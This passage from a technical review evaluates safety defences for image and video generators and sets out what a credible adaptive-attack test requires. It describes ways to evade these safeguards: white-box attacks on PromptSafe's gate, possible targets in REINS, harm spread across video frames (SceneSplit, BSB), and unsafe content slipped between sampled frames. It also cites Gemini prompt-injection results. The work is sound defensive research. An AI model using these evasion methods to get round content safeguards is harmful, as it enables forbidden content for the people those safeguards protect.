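Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning, and kept 572 pairs. They trained the soft prompt so that adding it to an unsafe prompt moves the denoiser's prediction away from its original value and towards the prediction for the safe rewrite. Another term in the training objective keeps predictions for the safe prompts unchanged. PromptSafe uses four soft prompts, for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and adds all of them to every request.

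A separate classifier, the gate, estimates how harmful the request is and scales the soft prompt accordingly:

v′ = γ · v\*

Here v\* is the trained vector and γ is the gate's score, which should be near 1 for a harmful prompt and near 0 for a harmless one. With this defence, an average of 2.36 per cent of images across the four categories were unsafe, compared with 38.19 per cent without it.

Jing and colleagues report two attacks, on a version of PromptSafe that started with a higher unsafe rate:

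| Test | Unsafe images | CLIP score (higher means a closer match to the prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.25% | 26.10 |
| Attack on the soft prompt's training | 9.13% | 26.16 |
| Attack on the gate | 11.00% | 24.59 |

The attack on training disturbs the denoiser's noise predictions while the developer is optimising the soft prompt. Few outsiders could do this, and it is closer to sabotage than to an adaptive attack, which targets a finished defence.

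The attack on the gate is closer to a real test. It uses white-box access to change the text embedding, within a fixed limit, so that the gate misjudges the prompt. It lowered the gate's accuracy on harmful prompts from 99.13 to 69.63 per cent and their average score from 0.99 to 0.59. It also raised the average score of harmless prompts from 0.07 to 0.34, and the resulting pictures matched those prompts less well.

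Under this attack, the soft prompt kept more than half of its strength on average. If an attacker could reduce γ to zero, the formula would remove the soft prompt and leave ordinary Stable Diffusion. The 11 per cent therefore reflects how far this particular attack moved the gate. Jing and colleagues trained the gate only to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so an attack with more steps or a looser limit would probably have moved it further. But an attacker who can only type prompts can't adjust the embedding directly and might do worse.

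Jing and colleagues also tested prompts from two existing jailbreak methods. PromptSafe cut one method's success rate from 13.75 to 1.25 per cent and the other's from 8.40 to 0.42 per cent, but these results add little evidence because most of the prompts had already failed on the undefended generator. The fixed MMA-Diffusion prompts are better evidence, since they produced unsafe images 88.0 per cent of the time without PromptSafe and 1.5 per cent with it.

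### Do the attacker's aims really conflict?

Qi and colleagues attribute SafeGuider's low figure to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The prompt must carry the unsafe meaning for the generator to draw it, but must also hide that meaning from the recogniser. Most of the prompts that evaded the recogniser in their tests had become harmless, which illustrates this trade-off.

If this argument holds in general, better optimisation could not help the attacker much, because every change that helped evade the defence would also make the output less like the forbidden image.

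The argument holds if the guard detects every prompt that makes the generator produce the concept, because no search can then find an exception. If the guard misses some of those prompts, the two aims still conflict on average, but an attacker only needs to find an exception, such as the token that SAFREE's projection left unchanged in the two-number example.

SafeGuider comes closer to recognising everything than an ordinary prompt filter does, because its recogniser uses the generator's own text encoder, which removes one source of disagreement between the two. A separate filter may interpret a sentence quite differently from the generator, and *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a general weakness of systems that put a filter in front of an image generator.

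SafeGuider has other weaknesses. Its recogniser uses only one of the 77 vectors in the text embedding, whereas Stable Diffusion's denoiser can draw on all of them. The recogniser also learned what counts as unsafe from particular collections of prompts. Visual synonyms exploit the denoiser's visual associations, which may not show up in the text embedding. In the tests for *AEGIS*, SafeGuider let through nudity in 7 per cent of images from I2P prompts but 37 per cent of those from visual synonyms.

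The 37 per cent needs some caution, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. These made up about half of its detections when the undefended generator ran the same prompts, and *AEGIS* doesn't report their share for SafeGuider. Still, the undefended generator's rate on visual synonyms was 98 per cent, so SafeGuider stopped many of them but missed a substantial share.

Qi and colleagues' choice of attack may also have exaggerated the conflict. MMA-Diffusion pulls a prompt's embedding towards that of an openly unsafe prompt, which is the kind of embedding the recogniser is trained to flag. The recogniser's training data even included 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. But an unsafe picture may come from an embedding that doesn't resemble the usual unsafe ones. An attack that matched the denoiser's predictions, as P4D does, or learned from the finished pictures, as RPG-RT does,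 would not have the conflict built into its objective.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a counterexample to the general argument. Its attackers also had two aims that seem incompatible, but the adaptive version of AdvI2I usually found images that achieved both.

AEGIS narrows the gap further than SafeGuider does, because it responds to visual content as the denoiser forms it. How much further depends on the model. FLUX.1, a newer image generator, uses a transformer as its denoiser, as recent video models do. The designers of AEGIS had to identify a new set of heads for it, and the results on fixed prompts were much weaker:

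| Prompts for nudity | Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AEGIS | FLUX.1, no defence | FLUX.1 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 2% | 37.00% | 13.43% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 1% | 39.00% | 7.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 9% | 86.32% | 47.76% |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 3% | 85.39% | 39.70% |

On FLUX.1, nearly half of the Ring-A-Bell prompts already worked, so an attacker would hardly need to adapt. The generator can evidently render a lot of content that the steered heads don't control.

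### How hard the attackers tried

The low success rates would be more convincing if the attacks had been thorough. A thorough attack on a defended sampler should compute gradients through the entire sampler, make several attempts at each request, increase its budget until the success rate levels off, and succeed more often than simpler attacks. The table applies these checks to the optimised attack on each defence, but excludes the sabotage of PromptSafe's training.

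| Check | SafeGuider | AEGIS | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the defended sampler | No, only through the text encoder and recogniser | Not shown, as the attack used a surrogate denoising process | No, only through the gate |
| Several attempts per request | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Growing budget | No, only the balance of aims varied | No, only the balance of aims varied | No, one setting |
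| Better than simpler attacks | Yes, slightly better than fixed P4D prompts and extra end markers | No, Ring-A-Bell prompts did better | No direct comparison |

The missing gradients matter most for AEGIS, which changes the denoiser at every step, and least for evading SafeGuider's recogniser, which runs before sampling starts. A search that leaves out AEGIS's changes can't optimise the attack to compensate for them. But attacks on the guidance defences sometimes worked better when the search left the defence out, so AEGIS needs testing with and without its changes in the search.

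SafeGuider's 1.84 per cent figure could rise considerably with repeated attempts. Resubmitting the same prompt would not help against the recogniser, which always gives it the same score, but an attacker could repeat the search from different starting points. If each search had an independent 1.84 per cent chance of success, ten searches would succeed for about 17 per cent of requests. The true figure would be lower if most successes came from the same few requests, and higher if a better attack raised the chance for each search.

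SafeGuider has the strongest test of the three. Its attacker knew the defence, used an objective that included both the concept and the recogniser, and tried several strategies. Qi and colleagues also reported evasion and unsafe output separately, which shows why most attempts failed. PromptSafe's test is narrower, but it exposed a weakness and showed that the gate most needs strengthening.

All of these adaptive results come from the teams that designed the defences. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have confirmed or refuted them with its own adaptive attack. AEGIS is only a few months old, so other groups have had little time to try.

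SafeGuider is the only one of the three that other groups have clearly re-tested, and they used fixed prompts. Jing and colleagues found that an average of 8.33 per cent of its images were unsafe, from 3.48 per cent for disturbing content to 11.44 per cent for sexual content. *AEGIS* reports nudity rates of 7 per cent on I2P, 22 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and 37 per cent on visual synonyms. Both groups counted unsafe images, including any that SafeGuider made from rewritten prompts, whereas Qi and colleagues' headline figures count only the prompts that got past the recogniser. Both groups were also comparing SafeGuider with their own defence, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, SafeGuider's unsafe rates on these fixed prompts were several times the 1.84 per cent that Qi and colleagues report under adaptive attack.

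## REINS and other video defences, and what they were tested against

SafeGuider, AEGIS and PromptSafe were each tested against an attack that their own designers had built to defeat them. Four recent defences for video generators (REINS, T2VShield, TrajShield and SafeCA) were tested only on prompts that had not, as far as is reported, been adapted to them. All four made unsafe videos rarer in their designers' tests, and the papers present this as robustness. But SAFREE also did well in tests of this kind before an adaptive attack defeated it. Video adds a further problem, because a sequence of events can show something forbidden even when no single frame or sentence of the prompt does.

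### One direction from unsafe to safe

REINS, which Kundu and colleagues released in June 2026, changes the hidden states of a video model's transformer. To choose the direction of the change, they generated 500 videos from risky prompts and used a classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They recorded the model's hidden states at every layer during the first half of denoising, then averaged them over those steps and all the patches of the clip, which gave one vector per layer for each video.

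They then looked for the direction in which these vectors depend most on the labels, using a technique called supervised principal component analysis. With only two labels, the answer has a simple form:

δ = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average vector of the safe videos and m₀ that of the unsafe ones. The result, δ, has length 1 and points from the average unsafe video towards the average safe one. (The paper's appendix describes a more elaborate version that combines six components at each denoising step.)

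During the first half of generation, REINS adds this direction to the hidden state h of every patch at one chosen layer:

h′ = h + λ · δ

The number λ sets the strength of the push. REINS then rescales each channel (one position in the vector, taken across all patches) to its original overall size, because a strong push would otherwise shift the colours. It makes the same change to both predictions that classifier-free guidance combines. The model runs as usual in the second half of generation.

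The best results came from pushing the hidden states in layers about halfway through the network. Pushing in an early layer had little effect. Pushing in a late layer could produce a perfect safety rate, but only because it ruined the video, leaving nothing for a classifier to flag as unsafe. When Kundu and colleagues applied the same method to the latent instead of the hidden states, weak pushes changed nothing and strong ones left single-colour or noisy frames.

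REINS applies the same push to every request so, unlike AEGIS and PromptSafe, it has no gate that an attacker could use to switch the defence off. It also pushes harmless requests, and the paper reports no separate results for those.

### Results on nine models

Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on nine open video models with two datasets of risky requests, SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench. The table gives the safety rate, the share of videos that their classifier labelled safe.

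| Model | SafeSora, no defence | SafeSora, REINS | SafeWatch-Bench, no defence | SafeWatch-Bench, REINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Mochi-1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Allegro | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| CogVideoX-5B, image input | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
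| LTX-Video, image input | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Wan2.2-5B, image input | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

REINS helped every model on both datasets, which is good evidence that the models' hidden states carry a usable safety signal. But with REINS on, simply typing in the requests still produced unsafe videos, on average 26 per cent of the time on SafeSora and 54 per cent on SafeWatch-Bench.

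The videos also lost some quality. An automatic scorer compared each steered clip with its unsteered version, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no difference. On SafeSora, the steered clips won on visual quality 38.9 per cent of the time on average, and no more than 20 per cent for the three models that start from an image. Motion scored better, with average win rates of 49.2 per cent on SafeSora and 61.9 per cent on SafeWatch-Bench.

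The same classifier labelled the calibration videos and scored the results, so REINS's measured gains could partly reflect that classifier's quirks. Kundu and colleagues checked for this with a second classifier, trained on the other dataset, and found the same general pattern. The check is worthwhile, but both classifiers use only eight frames of each clip and would probably miss some of the same things.

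### A safety rate that rose under attack

In a table of safety methods, Kundu and colleagues list REINS as attack-robust. The evidence is one experiment on Wan2.1-1.3B with the first 500 prompts from the published MMA-Diffusion collection, whose designers had tuned them to an image generator's text encoder. They compared the results with those for SafeSora prompts:

| Defence | SafeSora prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts |
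|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a prompt filter | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| REINS | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Kundu and colleagues computed the REINS direction from SafeSora videos and did not recompute it for the new prompts. The experiment therefore shows that REINS also works on prompts unlike those it learned from, but not how it would fare against someone trying to defeat it.

With REINS, the safety rate was 0.72 on ordinary SafeSora prompts and 0.79 on the supposed attack, so anyone who wanted an unsafe video of any kind would have done better with the ordinary prompts. An attacker who knows about REINS changes a prompt only if the change makes REINS more likely to fail, and can otherwise submit the original. For a fixed set of requests, a competent attack should therefore never raise the defended safety rate, except by chance.

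The rise probably reflects the difference in content between the two prompt collections. SafeSora covers twelve unsafe categories, whereas the MMA-Diffusion prompts are for "not safe for work" content, and SAFREE also protected video generators best against sexual content. Some of the tuned prompts may also have lost their effect on Wan, which uses a different text encoder. The paper does not test the same requests in plain words, which would have separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the attack.

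Kundu and colleagues contrast REINS with the prompt filter, whose safety rate they describe as collapsing under attack. The filter's rate fell from 0.67 with the SafeSora prompts to 0.61 with the MMA-Diffusion prompts, but the undefended model's rate fell further, so the filter's improvement over no defence grew from 0.15 to 0.19. If a larger improvement under attack makes REINS robust, the filter is robust too.

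They also argue that an attack can change the wording a filter reads, but does not control the hidden states that REINS adjusts. That is true of MMA-Diffusion, which was not designed to control them. But the model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so anyone who chooses the prompt has some influence over them, and a white-box attacker can calculate how much. Including REINS in that calculation would be fairly easy because it consists of an addition and a rescaling, both of which have usable gradients. The main obstacle would be the computing power needed to differentiate through a video model.

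Two features of REINS would be natural targets. First, it applies the same push for every prompt. Negative prompts are similarly fixed, and Pham and colleagues beat them with an exaggerated version of the concept. Second, a single direction accounts for only about 68 per cent of the safety-related variation in the hidden states. Adding more directions made little difference in the paper's tests, but those tests did not include an attacker looking for unsafe content in the remaining 32 per cent. An attacker limited to typed prompts might not be able to exploit either feature.

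The appendix gives further details of the MMA-Diffusion experiment but no adaptive test. It also discusses the risk that someone with the weights could reverse the direction to push the model towards unsafe content. Kundu and colleagues suggest that developers use the reversed direction to produce difficult training examples for safety classifiers.

### Three defences with broader tests

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects a generator without access to its weights or hidden states. A multimodal language model reasons step by step about what the prompt might produce, compares it with stored examples of safe and unsafe videos, and rewrites the risky parts. After generation, a second stage splits the video into segments of several lengths. It blocks the whole video if an image classifier or an analysis of an automatic caption flags any segment.

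The T2VShield paper's threat model describes an adaptive black-box attacker, but its experiments used 280 fixed prompts from the T2VSafetyBench benchmark and 50 from the SafeWatch dataset. With the benchmark prompts, T2VShield cut the attack success rate (here the share of prompts that yielded an unsafe video) from 52.9 to 17.2 per cent on the open model Open-Sora.

Liang and colleagues point out that an attacker could save time by refining a prompt on small videos and then using it on large ones. Without a defence, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate at every resolution tested, between 52.4 and 53.1 per cent, and small videos took much less time to generate. Cao and colleagues had saved time in a similar way by training RPG-RT on single frames. Nobody reports having run this kind of search against T2VShield.

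*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites prompts, but it accounts for how the scene is likely to develop. A language model separates the setting from the action and predicts the beginning, middle and end of the clip. It scores each stage for unsafe content, for a dangerous change from the previous stage and for where events seem to be heading, and uses the highest score. If a stage exceeds the threshold, the model rewrites the action from that point on and leaves the setting unchanged.

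On 700 plainly worded T2VSafetyBench prompts, TrajShield reduced the average attack success rate across six video services from 70.2 to 17.8 per cent. Three people labelled some of the same results, and the success rates from their majority verdicts were within two percentage points of the automatic judge's. Zou and colleagues also tested TrajShield against four published attacks: Ring-A-Bell and DACA, which were developed for image generators, and SceneSplit and SPARK, which target video. With TrajShield, each attack's average success rate fell to between about 6 and 21 per cent.

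The TrajShield paper takes these consistently low success rates as a sign that the defence does not depend on the type of attack. But attacks designed for systems without TrajShield would be expected to do poorly against it anyway. On one service, SPARK succeeded against the defence 12.86 per cent of the time and the plain prompts 18.29 per cent, so, as with REINS, the attacker would have done better with the plain prompts.

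An attack on TrajShield or T2VShield would mainly target the language model that does the rewriting. This is a concern because Nasr and colleagues broke many language-model defences with adaptive attacks. The choice of model matters even without an attacker. When Zou and colleagues tried five language models in TrajShield, the success rate for gory content ranged from 16 to 42 per cent.

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) works on the generator's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It first runs harmless prompts through the model and records the normal range of attention at selected layers and steps. When a new prompt produces attention outside that range, SafeCA reduces the influence of the tokens responsible.

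SafeCA was tested on benchmark prompts and four published attacks. Three of the attacks, SneakyPrompt, AutoDAN and DACA, had been adapted to video, which is different from adapting them to SafeCA. The fourth, T2V-OptJail, was designed for video and searches for more effective prompt wordings. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Prompts | No defence | SafeCA |
|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.29% | 23.93% |
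| SneakyPrompt | 57.14% | 18.33% |
| AutoDAN | 61.07% | 20.46% |
| DACA | 25.56% | 9.51% |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.29% | 24.33% |

Without a defence, three of the four attacks did better than the benchmark's own prompts. With SafeCA, only T2V-OptJail did, by 0.4 percentage points, or about one video in 280. The attacks lost almost all their advantage, perhaps because SafeCA is especially good at suppressing the odd wording that optimisers produce. But Liang and colleagues do not report rerunning any of the searches with SafeCA in place. An informed attacker could reuse the existing prompts and at least match the best rate in the right-hand column, 24.33 per cent, so that figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what such an attacker could achieve.

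Their threat model assumes the attacker can only enter text prompts, although the experiments use Open-Sora and CogVideo, open models that are available to anyone. SafeCA's main correction grows smoothly as attention moves further beyond the normal range. A white-box tester could therefore run a prompt search that penalises leaving that range, much as Qi and colleagues did with SafeGuider's recogniser.

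### What the four tests have in common

The table sets out the main robustness test for each defence. For REINS, it converts the safety rates into the share of unsafe videos.

| Defence | Where it acts | Prompts and attacks used | Did an attack take the defence into account? | Unsafe videos, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINS | Hidden states | 500 MMA-Diffusion prompts | No | 58% → 21% (Wan2.1-1.3B) |
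| T2VShield | Prompt and finished clip | 280 T2VSafetyBench and 50 SafeWatch prompts | None reported, although the threat model allows it | 52.9% → 17.2% (T2VSafetyBench, Open-Sora) |
| TrajShield | Prompt | 700 T2VSafetyBench and 50 SafeWatch prompts; Ring-A-Bell, DACA, SceneSplit, SPARK | None reported | 70.2% → 17.8% (T2VSafetyBench, average of six services) |
| SafeCA | Cross-attention | 280 T2VSafetyBench and 300 SafeWatch prompts; SneakyPrompt, AutoDAN, DACA, T2V-OptJail | None reported | 54.3% → 23.9% (T2VSafetyBench) |

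The last column cannot be used to rank the defences, because results for the same defence vary too much between papers. SafeCA's headline claim is a reduction of about 20 per cent compared with T2VShield. On Open-Sora, Liang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 23.41 per cent with SafeCA and 29.53 per cent with T2VShield. The T2VShield paper, which has the same lead author, gives T2VShield's rate on that model as 17.2 per cent in its main results and 22.4 per cent in a later table. Either figure would put T2VShield ahead of SafeCA. The undefended rates in the two papers were almost identical, at 52.9 and 52.32 per cent, so an easier set of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap.

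SAFREE's results vary even more. In the T2VShield experiments, it barely changed the success rate on CogVideoX, from 55.6 to 55.3 per cent. In the SafeCA experiments, it cut the rate on CogVideo from 62.14 to 36.51 per cent. Both papers were comparing a rival with their own method, as in the re-tests of SafeGuider.

Results differ between studies even for undefended systems. Zou and colleagues found that plain T2VSafetyBench prompts succeeded 90.71 per cent of the time on Sora 2, while Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Safe Boundaries*, found a rate of 32.7 per cent on the same service. Both studies used 50 prompts from each of the benchmark's 14 categories. The service may have changed between the studies, the prompts may have differed, and the judges may have applied different standards. A defence could therefore lower the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first study,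 but by at most 32.7 in the second.

### Harm spread over time

A video generator can spread forbidden content over time, whereas an image generator has to fit it all into one picture. Suppose a service forbids videos of broken vases, and someone asks for a cat nudging a vase along a high shelf. The prompt mentions nothing broken, but in a believable clip the vase may well fall and smash. Zou and colleagues call this temporally emergent risk, because the generator adds the forbidden event as it generates the later frames.

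In other cases, even the frames look innocent. A video could show the letters of a protected brand name one after another, so that no frame contains the name but a viewer can easily read it. Zou and colleagues capture the difference with two measures:

R_frame = max over t of S(vₜ)

R_clip = max over t₁ ≤ t₂ of S(vₜ₁, …, vₜ₂)

vₜ is frame t, and S is 1 if its input is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The first measure is 1 if any single frame is unsafe. The second also counts stretches of video that are unsafe only as a whole, such as the one that spells out the brand name. T2VShield's threat model uses the first kind of definition, under which an attack succeeds only if at least one frame breaks the rules, so the brand-name clip would not count as a successful attack.

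Attackers already exploit the order of events. SceneSplit, from 2025, spreads harmful content across scenes that each look harmless, and BSB, which Peng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, relies on content that the prompt implies between frames. On four commercial services, Peng and colleagues measured success rates of 51.4 to 56.0 per cent for SceneSplit and 60.4 to 69.6 per cent for BSB, compared with 32.7 to 39.2 per cent for plain benchmark prompts. Limiting the number of attempts might not help much, since BSB needed an average of only 2.46 generated videos per request in the test where Peng and colleagues counted them.

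Zou and colleagues report still higher success rates on undefended Sora 2, 93.29 per cent for SceneSplit and 95.14 per cent for SPARK. But plain prompts succeeded 90.71 per cent of the time on the same model, so spreading the harm out could have added only a few points. The comparison by Peng and colleagues is better evidence that the order of events gives attackers an advantage.

A filter that judges each sentence of a prompt separately would struggle to stop these attacks, because it would need to read the whole story and predict what the generator is likely to add. TrajShield tries to do this, and it is the only one of the four defences whose designers tested it on SceneSplit. Its weakness is that it relies on a language model to predict how a different model will continue the scene. An attacker can look for prompts where the prediction is wrong, and because TrajShield predicts only three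 stages, it could miss harmful content that appears between them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that three stages may be too few for long or complicated videos.

Checking frames one at a time did not work well in the T2VShield experiments either. Liang and colleagues sampled ten frames from each video and blocked it if an image classifier flagged any of them. The attack success rate fell from 55.6 to 54.9 per cent on CogVideoX and from 52.9 to 43.8 per cent on Open-Sora. They attributed the poor results to unsafe content that appears only briefly. That may be part of the reason, but the classifier was built to recognise "not safe for work" pictures, and the benchmark also covers copyright, misinformation and other subjects that it would not detect in any number of frames.

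Another result from those experiments casts doubt on the judge, GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a guard, showing it one frame per second, and the attack success rate on CogVideoX fell to 47.2 per cent. If the guard and the judge had classified the videos the same way, the guard would have blocked nearly every video that the judge counted as unsafe. Either the two used different standards or GPT-4o gave different answers about the same videos, and in both cases the success rates depend heavily on how the testers set up the judge.

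Judges, like guards, can miss events that fall between sampled frames. At one frame per second, an event visible for a quarter of a second has only a one in four chance of appearing in the sample. The REINS tests used eight frames from a 33-frame Wan2.1 clip, so the classifier would miss something visible for two frames about half the time. If the judge misses the event, the attack appears to have failed and the defence to have worked. Peng and colleagues showed GPT-5 all the sampled frames together, which helps a judge follow a sequence such as the letters of the brand name but cannot recover what happened between the samples.

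Zou and colleagues' human labellers largely agreed with the automatic judge, so brief events probably did not distort those results much. But the prompts were not written to exploit the gaps between sampled frames. An attacker who knew the sampling rate could favour content that appears and disappears quickly, which might lower the measured success rate while raising the real one.

REINS may have a related problem in its calibration, which averages hidden states over the whole clip. A brief unsafe event contributes little to that average, much as a small object against a busy background contributes little in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, so the direction REINS learns may mostly describe content that stays on screen. REINS then applies that direction to every part of the clip, including the brief events, so it is hard to predict how the averaging affects its protection. Kundu and colleagues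 mention in their appendix that individually harmless prompts can combine over time into an unsafe video. They treat this as a weakness of prompt filters, and they tested REINS only on attack prompts written for still images.

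## What a credible test of a video safety method requires

REINS, T2VShield, TrajShield and SafeCA all made unsafe videos rarer, but nobody reports an attack designed to defeat any of them. Running one would help but might not be enough. Tramèr and colleagues found that some classifier defences had already faced adaptive tests that were too weak to show their flaws. How testers build an attack and count its results matters as much as whether they run one.

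A test can support a claim of robustness if the testers:

1. state the threat model, including what counts as a success
2. freeze the defence before they build the attack
3. put the whole defence in the attacker's objective
4. also search with the defence switched off, then try the results with it on
5. count a request as broken if any attack breaks it
6. show how success grows with the attacker's budget
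7. judge the whole clip
8. report over-blocking and video quality at the same setting.

### Fixing the claim and the defence

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a success, which requests attackers are likely to make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. If two studies differ on any of these, they have estimated different quantities. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. For video, one paper might report the share of clips that show a broken vase, and another the share of requests that produce at least one such clip in ten. Both are attack success rates, but comparing them would not show which defence is better.

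A precise success criterion can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a response unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Counting every clip that contains a vase would have the same problem. A better rule would count clips in which an ordinary viewer, watching at normal speed, sees the vase break.

The threat model also has to list the inputs an attacker controls. Some video generators accept a starting picture, a random seed or separate prompts for successive scenes, and a test that varied only the prompt can't support claims about the other inputs. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the threat model too. An attack that goes beyond it may be valuable research, but it doesn't refute a claim made under that model.

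Google's experience with its Gemini models shows why the defence has to stay fixed. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied hostile instructions hidden in emails and other material that the model reads. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks. When the team reran 1,799 attack prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, 92 per cent succeeded on the old model and 18 per cent on the new one. The team then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the best one succeeded in 94.6 per cent of test cases in one scenario and 53.6 per cent in another. The old prompts covered a wider range of scenarios, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the team acknowledges that testing with those prompts alone would have misled them.

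If designers change a defence in response to an attack, that attack becomes static, because it was not adapted to the new version. Designers can make such repairs, but the search for attacks then has to start again. Freezing the defence for a test means fixing its thresholds, keyword lists and steering strength as well as its code.

### Searching with the defence on and off

The attacker's problem is to find an allowed input that makes the defended system fail as often as possible:

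maximise E_z [ S(V(x, z)) ] over all x in X

Here x is the input, X is the set of inputs the threat model allows, and z is the random starting noise. V(x, z) is the clip the defended system returns, and S is 1 if the clip meets the success criterion and 0 otherwise. E_z is the average over the noise.

V has to include every part of the defence, from the prompt filter to the check on the finished clip. If testers leave out the final check, the attack's search may settle on inputs that the check always blocks, and the system will look stronger than it is.

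S has no useful gradient, so testers usually optimise a smoother score instead. They should make sure that an input with a perfect score would produce the forbidden content, which the attack in *AEGIS* did not guarantee.

A complicated defence can make the full objective hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues often found that only one or two components mattered, and that attacks aimed at those were simpler and stronger. Testers can also target selected components, as long as they score the results against the whole system.

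Searching for attacks with the defence switched off is a separate precaution, which also helped when Chin and colleagues attacked Safe Latent Diffusion. Google's team tried three search methods against eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive search did at least as well as a search on the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, so an adaptive search alone would have understated the risk. The defence probably gave the search a poor signal in those cases, as in gradient masking.

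A credible test needs several attacks, because one may fail where another succeeds. In one scenario Google tested on Gemini 2.5, three attacks succeeded 94.6, 59.6 and 0 per cent of the time. A team that used only the third would have reported a perfect defence. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in image generation when they tested RECE, a method that edits a model's weights to erase a concept. Optimised prompts brought the concept back in 7.2 per cent of images, and learned embeddings did so in 58.2 per cent.

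Testers should record the result of every attack on every request. If one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and another succeeds on a different 20, the defence has failed on 40, although each attack's success rate is 20 per cent.

### Success against budget

Suppose each clip has a 2 per cent chance of showing the forbidden content. If the clips are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 shows it is

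1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A defence that sounds 98 per cent effective therefore fails about 64 per cent of the time against someone willing to generate 50 clips. This assumes that every request has the same 2 per cent chance. If some requests are easier than others, the same average gives a lower figure:

| How the 2% average arises | Requests broken within 50 clips |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance per clip | 64% |
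| Half have a 4% chance, the rest none | 44% |
| One in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% |

When Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to a language model, the average success rate on a single attempt barely changed as the answers were made more random, except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success chances across prompts changed a great deal. Testers therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from an average. They need to generate many clips for each request and count the requests that produce at least one unsafe clip.

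A graph of these counts should separate the clips an attacker generates while searching for an input from those generated with the finished input. Someone can do the search once and share the result, so later users may only need to generate the second group. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final value is only a lower bound. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they levelled off, which took between 100 and 10,000 optimisation steps.

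A test with no failures also leaves room for doubt. Suppose testers attack 50 independent requests and break none. The highest true failure rate that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time is the p that solves

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.058. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 5.8 per cent. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, testers would need 299 requests without a failure, and to bring it below 0.1 per cent they would need 2,995.

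The requests have to be drawn independently from the kind of request the claim covers. Fifty clips from one prompt show only how the method performs on that prompt. The limit also applies only to the attack and budget tested, since a better attack would have a different p.

### Judging the whole clip

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, attack video generators with prompts that describe only how a scene begins and ends, leaving the model to generate the middle. The attack needs only black-box access and succeeded more often than earlier methods against commercial services. The unsafe content can appear in the middle frames alone, so a judge given only the start and end of the clip would miss it.

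Chen and colleagues take a frame every half second from five-second clips and count a clip as unsafe if any of those frames is. This rule can detect a vase breaking halfway through a clip, but it can't detect harmless frames that are unsafe as a sequence, such as a brand name spelled out letter by letter. Three of their 14 test categories concern such sequences. A judge therefore needs to see the frames together and in order, and people should watch at least a random sample of the clips in full.

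When the attacker supplies the starting picture, the judge also has to distinguish what the generator added from what was already there. Lu and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they hid part of a picture and had edited models fill the gap. A classifier run on the whole picture found the erased concept in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of cases for all seven edited models, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited one, probably because it recognised the concept from the part that was never hidden. A video judge would make the same mistake if it counted a Van Gogh in the user's own first frame as a successful attack.

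Every judge makes errors, and the reported rate reflects them:

r_obs = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Here r is the true share of unsafe clips, s is the share of unsafe clips that the judge flags, f is the share of safe clips that it flags, and r_obs is the share that the testers report as unsafe. Suppose s is 70 per cent and f is 5 per cent. The testers will report 44 per cent for an undefended generator with a true unsafe rate of 60 per cent, and 6.3 per cent for a defended one with a true rate of 2 per cent. These errors make the defence look less effective than it is. But if the defence leaves only brief unsafe moments that the judge tends to miss, s will be lower for the defended generator, and the defence will look too good.

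False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when testers make many attempts per request and count any success. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe clips and its errors are independent, a perfect defence would appear to fail at least once in 50 clips for 92 per cent of requests. People therefore need to confirm the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand for all of theirs. They also need to check some of the clips that the judge passed, to find unsafe ones it missed. If a model's scores guide the attack, a different judge should score the results.

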